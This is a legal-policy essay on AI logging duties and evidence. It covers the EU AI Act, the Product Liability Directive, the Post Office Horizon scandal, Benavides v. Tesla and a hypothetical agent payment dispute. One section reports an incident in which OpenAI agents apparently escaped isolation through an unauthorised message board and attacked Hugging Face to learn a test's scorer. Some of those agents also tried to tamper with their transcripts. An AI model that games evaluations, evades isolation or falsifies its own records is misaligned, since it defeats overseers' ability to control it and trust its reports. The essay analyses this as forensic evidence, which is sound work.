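| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
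| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority the documents it needs and access to the logs, after a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set the later dates. The first applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the second to AI in products under Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators had planned to start in August 2026, but according to the preamble, standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

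According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must capture events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which include face recognition in public places. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

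Article 12 of the AI Act does not require hashes, signatures or an outside checkpoint. A provider could keep a credit-scoring log in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit, and still comply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but this does not cover the owner of a log. The lane-keeping recorder described earlier has stronger legal protection, because the UN regulation expressly requires its manufacturer to guard the data against manipulation.

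Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule that providers must keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, especially on data protection, sets a different period. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the same six-month minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. A recruiter who uses a provider's website may hold almost no logs. If a hosting company stores them and deletes them after a month, the recruiter and the provider could each argue that they had no control over them.

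Many existing systems will stay outside these rules. If a company has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lender whose scoring system is in use by November 2027 and barely changes afterwards may never need an Article 12 log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For Annex I products, the Commission can also relax the logging duties where other product law gives equal or better protection.

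Regulation 2026/1744 gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, one power that is useful in investigations. The Office can order companies under its supervision to keep all the data and documents it needs to check compliance, and can fine those that ignore the order. It mainly supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. An order can stop a company from deleting logs during an investigation, but it doesn't help if the company never recorded the relevant events.

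### A right to an explanation before a duty to log

Article 86 is the only one of the five rules that gives a right directly to the person affected. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* lists the exceptions, which include safety systems for road traffic and water, gas and electricity supplies.

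Mahale points out that this right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the logs and technical documents that could support one are not compulsory until December 2027. Until then, a lender may have no records to draw on when a rejected borrower asks for an explanation.

The lender might also deny that the right has taken effect. The amended calendar, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones Article 6 of the AI Act, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, and the lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that rule applies. The borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The borrower's reading seems better because legislators postponed the logging duties without postponing Article 86, but a court would have to decide.

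*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Challenging a decision is hard without a record. A lender can write that "the score was one factor and an experienced employee made the final decision", and the borrower cannot check either claim. Article 86 does not entitle the borrower to the log. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and that authority can ask the lender, but this route depends on someone taking up the case.

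A lender needs specific records to support its statement about the employee. IAPP argues that the real evidence of human oversight is the named reviewer, what that person has the power to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the process for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It notes that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof.

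### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

Under Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person who sues can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, including logs. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than deliver a million lines of log. A defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant in the same way.

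The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but Article 10 requires the court to presume one in three situations.

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

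The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the earlier example of an AI controller that overheats a boiler, if the manufacturer held a record of the temperatures and refused to produce it, the court would presume that the boiler was defective. But if the controller never recorded temperatures, the manufacturer would have nothing to disclose. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by treating a product that lacks legally required logging functions as one that breaks a mandatory requirement. If no other law required a log, the owner has to rely on the rule about complexity, which takes more argument.

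Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, adopted a bill in December 2025 to replace its existing product liability act. National procedure will still affect how easily claimants can get a disclosure order and what counts as failing to obey one.

### What Horizon's records were taken to prove

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when a court trusts a system's records and defendants cannot test them. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office treated the shortfall as money that the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud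 and false accounting in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

The record proved only that Horizon had calculated a shortfall. To convict, a court also had to accept that the calculation was right, that money was missing, and that the sub-postmaster was to blame. The Post Office often had little evidence for these points beyond the figure.

The sub-postmasters' contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but not for losses caused by software errors. In practice, the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in general. A branch had to accept Horizon's figures before it could move on to the next accounting period, and the Post Office treated that acceptance as agreement that the debt was real. Okafor's click is similarly weak evidence of agreement, because the software would not continue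 without it.

For years, the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could change the branch's accounts in Horizon, its computerised accounting system. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could insert, edit and delete transaction data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some inserted transactions would have looked like the sub-postmaster's own. The court also found that software errors had caused false shortfalls on many occasions.

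Remote access mattered even in branches where Fujitsu had changed nothing, because once staff elsewhere could make an entry under a sub-postmaster's name, the name no longer proved who had made it. The Post Office could have answered this objection with a reliable record of every remote change, written by someone other than Fujitsu. A hash chain with outside checkpoints would have exposed later edits to old entries, but not false shortfalls, which a faulty program would have written into the chain like any other entry.

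In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon and disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of English criminal trials unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. That left a presumption from case law that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

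The presumption that a computer was working properly saves time when nobody doubts the computer, but in a dispute the defendant has to find a fault using records that the other side holds. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors, and a sub-postmaster had no practical way to read it. The presumption is even harder to justify for an AI agent, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and an agent that is working properly can still choose the wrong account.

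Restoring section 69 would be a weak remedy, because under it courts accepted a short statement from a witness who was familiar with the computer, even if that witness was not an expert. It would help more to require the party relying on a system's output to disclose the system's error logs, audit reports and a record of who could change the data, before the other side has to identify a fault.

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on how courts should treat evidence that software generates. The ministry asked whether to separate it from material that a device only stores or transmits, such as photographs and text messages. The distinction is sensible because courts shouldn't need an expert report on every text message, but a log can contain both kinds of evidence. In Okafor's case, the log recorded the time of the click, but the model generated the statement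 "the supplier was verified". The call for evidence closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in place.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the records they wanted. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

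Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla maintained that it could not find any. A specialist working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer and found evidence that Tesla's servers had received the upload. Tesla's lawyers accepted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

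The victims' lawyers used the recovered data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before the impact, but the data did not settle who was to blame. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, while Autopilot was still steering. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. The victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

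On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict of about $243 million. Tesla had said it would appeal. Jurors do not publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data contributed to the punitive damages.

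Sending a copy of a log off the vehicle is usually good practice, because a crash can destroy the vehicle. In this case, the only intact copy ended up with the company that had the most to lose from it. The families got the evidence because a deleted file's contents often stay on a chip until something overwrites them, and because the families could afford a specialist.

### What investigators could conclude about the Hugging Face attack

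The agents in the Hugging Face case left a great deal of text. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its agents, which is a good argument for having a second party keep a record too. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, as did METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

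Much of METR's account concerns what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators can count messages and match actions against the systems that received them, so these findings do not depend on the agents giving honest reasons for their actions.

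Motive is harder to establish. An agent that wanted a high score might have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, or to find out how the test's scoring program worked. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be primarily about understanding the scorer, not stealing answer keys. This cautious wording is reasonable because some 700 agents may not have shared a single aim, and the evidence of their aims comes largely from what they wrote. The tests with planted hints found that models often leave influences out of their written reasoning. The agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts, which makes any particular passage less trustworthy.

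The messages between agents are still better evidence of motive than an answer to a question asked after the attack. Agents used them to coordinate during the attack, so what one agent wrote could change what others did, whereas an apology written in August could not have affected the attack. If many separate conversations discussed the scorer and the agents' later actions fit those discussions, an investigator has good grounds for a conclusion about motive even if some passages are false.

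The agents' transcripts could not establish criminal intent, because a model has no state of mind in law. A prosecutor or regulator would want to know what people at OpenAI knew about the agents' isolation, who approved the test, and whether anyone saw a warning and ignored it. Those facts would be in approval records, emails and alerts, which an investigation of the agents' conduct may not cover. A company could publish its agents' full transcripts and still withhold the records that bear on its own responsibility.

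### Why a firm may record less

Good logs help a firm that has done nothing wrong and harm one that has. In *Can you prove what your AI agent did?*, Redelinghuys (2026) focuses on the benefit to firms that have done nothing wrong. He argues that in any dispute over an agent, the firm will have to show which data the agent used, what triggered the action, and whether it stayed within its authority, and that most organisations cannot. He works for a security company and takes his figures from another vendor's survey, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. He also does not explain why a firm that expects to be at fault would want better records.

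A firm can have a financial incentive not to keep logs. Suppose it faces 100 disputes over payments of €48,000 each and was at fault in 40 of them. With complete logs, it loses those 40. Without logs, claimants can prove only 10, so the firm loses 30 fewer cases and saves €1.44 million.

Now suppose that courts presume fault in a share *s* of the disputes where the log is missing and the claimant has no other proof. A firm that keeps no logs then loses

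`10 + 90s`

cases, which is more than 40 once *s* exceeds one-third. On these figures, the presumption does not have to apply every time to make logging worthwhile, because a firm without logs also loses cases in which it was innocent.

The calculation changes if the firm logs everything and then mislays only the 40 logs that would harm it. It keeps the 60 logs that clear it and loses

`10 + 30s`

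cases. That is fewer than 40 unless *s* equals 1, so selective loss pays unless courts presume fault in every case or add a penalty for the loss itself. The model leaves out fines, reputation and the risk that a member of staff talks, all of which favour keeping the logs. It also assumes that the firm knows which logs are harmful, as it would after a complaint.

A firm can reduce its exposure without tampering with its logs by setting the shortest lawful retention period, leaving out the field that records what the approver saw, or discussing awkward cases by phone. Each choice could also be made for cost, privacy or convenience, so an outsider may never learn the real reason.

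### Mandatory fields and adverse inference

Mandatory fields make it harder for a firm to leave information out of a log unnoticed. If a law or standard required every payment record to state what the approver saw, a firm that left this out would break a rule, and an auditor could spot the gap and ask for a correction before any loss occurred. But it is hard to choose fields for thousands of uses. Legislators specified them for face recognition and automated lane-keeping, where they could predict the dispute, but not for credit scoring. A firm can also enter false information, so mandatory fields work best for facts that someone else records too.

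In an adverse inference, a court assumes that missing evidence would have harmed the party that should have produced it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this inference for electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. The court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but it can presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Intent is hard to prove when the evidence of it may also have been lost.

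Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive does not require bad intent, but it applies to evidence that the defendant has and fails to disclose. Neither rule helps much when nobody was required to write the log. A broader rule that presumed fault whenever a log was missing would penalize some honest firms whose disks had failed. In Zhao's example of the log lost in a storage move, an approval may well have existed. A fair rule could let the firm rebut the presumption with other evidence, and give a missing log more weight when the firm had been warned of a dispute, when only damaging records had disappeared, or when the missing field was compulsory.

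### Outside custody and protected reviews

An operator can't easily lose selected records if an outsider holds a copy. If an independent body had received the Model S's data at the same time as Tesla, the victims would not have needed to search a damaged car's computer. A copy held by an insurer or an auditor would likewise keep payment records available, which a checkpoint alone could not do. But the custodian becomes another target for thieves, sees confidential business information, and may have interests of its own. An insurer, for instance, might use the records to refuse cover. Encrypting the copy and giving the key to a third party, who releases it only under a court order, would reduce these risks.

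The fourth remedy is to protect people and organisations that record mistakes honestly, as aviation has long done. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a separate US law, litigants seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including its view of the probable cause, but they can use its purely factual reports.

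A similar division would suit AI logs. An organisation could protect the review in which staff discuss what they should have done differently, while the original log remains available as evidence. If the protection covered the log itself, Okafor could not use the words "account not shown", and a claimant would lose the best evidence of the firm's fault. Protecting the review would make staff less afraid to sign an honest second thought, but would do little to reduce the incentive to leave fields out of the log.

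Of the four measures, outside custody is the most effective against a firm willing to lose evidence deliberately, and mandatory fields are the most effective against one that never collects it. Adverse inference makes both somewhat more effective. Protecting reviews probably matters most in firms that already want to learn from their errors.

### Privacy and retention limits

Each extra field or copy may also expose personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A log of everything Okafor looked at during the day would help show whether the account number was on screen, but it would also be a detailed record of an employee's behaviour. A rule requiring a firm to keep everything "in case of a dispute" would be hard to reconcile with the regulation.

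Short retention periods can leave a company without logs when someone sues. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation can last ten years after the product reached the market, or twenty-five in some cases where an injury takes a long time to appear. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. That period may be longer than six months, but the Act does not tie it to the time people have to sue. A company could keep its logs for six months, delete them lawfully, and face a claim two years later.

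A workable compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The rule version, the amount, the approval fields and the hashes contain little personal data and can be kept for as long as claims are possible. Names, messages and screen contents can be encrypted and deleted sooner. When a complaint arrives, the organisation suspends deletion of related entries. A fixed schedule also helps an honest organisation, because a missing entry is not suspicious if every entry of the same age was deleted on the same day. The organisation would have to explain why a single week's entries disappeared after a complaint.

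### Who must produce what for the €48,000 payment

Neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the Product Liability Directive covers the payment to the fraudster, so the parties depend on contracts, payment law, data-protection law and the ordinary rules on evidence in civil courts, which differ between countries.

| Record | Who holds it | Who needs it, and how they could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for the payment, including "account not shown" | The firm | Okafor, through a request for personal data or an order in an employment case |
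| Confirmation window 1.4 and version 2 of PAY-3 | The firm | Okafor and any court that judges the click |
| Who changed the supplier file at 08:17 | The firm's IT department | Okafor, the supplier and the bank, mainly through a court order |
| The payment order and the result of the payee-name check | The bank | The firm, as the bank's customer |
| The requests sent to the model and its replies | The model provider and perhaps the firm | The firm, if the contract gives access and the provider has not deleted them |
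| The email that requested the new account, and evidence of a hacked mailbox | The firm and the supplier | Whichever of them accuses the other of carelessness |

The supplier needs very little of this. Once it produces the contract, the invoice and proof of delivery, the firm has to show that it paid. A log entry reading "payment successful" would not help the firm, because the bank's record shows that the money went to someone else.

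In a dispute with the bank, the firm has an advantage that the sub-postmasters lacked. Under EU payment law, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. But business customers can agree to give up this protection, so the firm should check its contract. The firm would struggle to deny authorisation, because it gave the agent its credentials. The record of the payee-name check is more useful to the firm, because the outcome may depend on whether the bank warned that the name did not match the account.

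In a dispute with Okafor, the firm holds almost all the evidence. Zhao notes that no record shows what a person understood, so the firm should not expect its log to prove that Okafor was careless. But the firm claims that Okafor approved the account, so it is fair to expect the firm to produce a record of the account as it appeared on the screen. If it cannot, a tribunal should be slow to accept the claim, whether the harness never wrote the record or somebody lost it.

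Okafor can also request some of the evidence before any hearing under the General Data Protection Regulation. The click, its time and the account name are probably Okafor's personal data because they concern an identifiable person. The firm normally has one month to supply a copy, and it can extend the time for complicated requests. It may withhold details that would reveal other people's data or business secrets, perhaps including the fraudster's account, but neither exception is likely to cover "account not shown".

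No outsider held a checkpoint of the log in September, so nobody can rule out edits made before Okafor requests the log. If Okafor gets a copy early and gives its hash to a lawyer the same day, they can at least detect any later change. Okafor should also ask the firm in writing to suspend its routine deletion of these records, because a court is more likely to hold the loss of a record against a firm that had been told to keep it.
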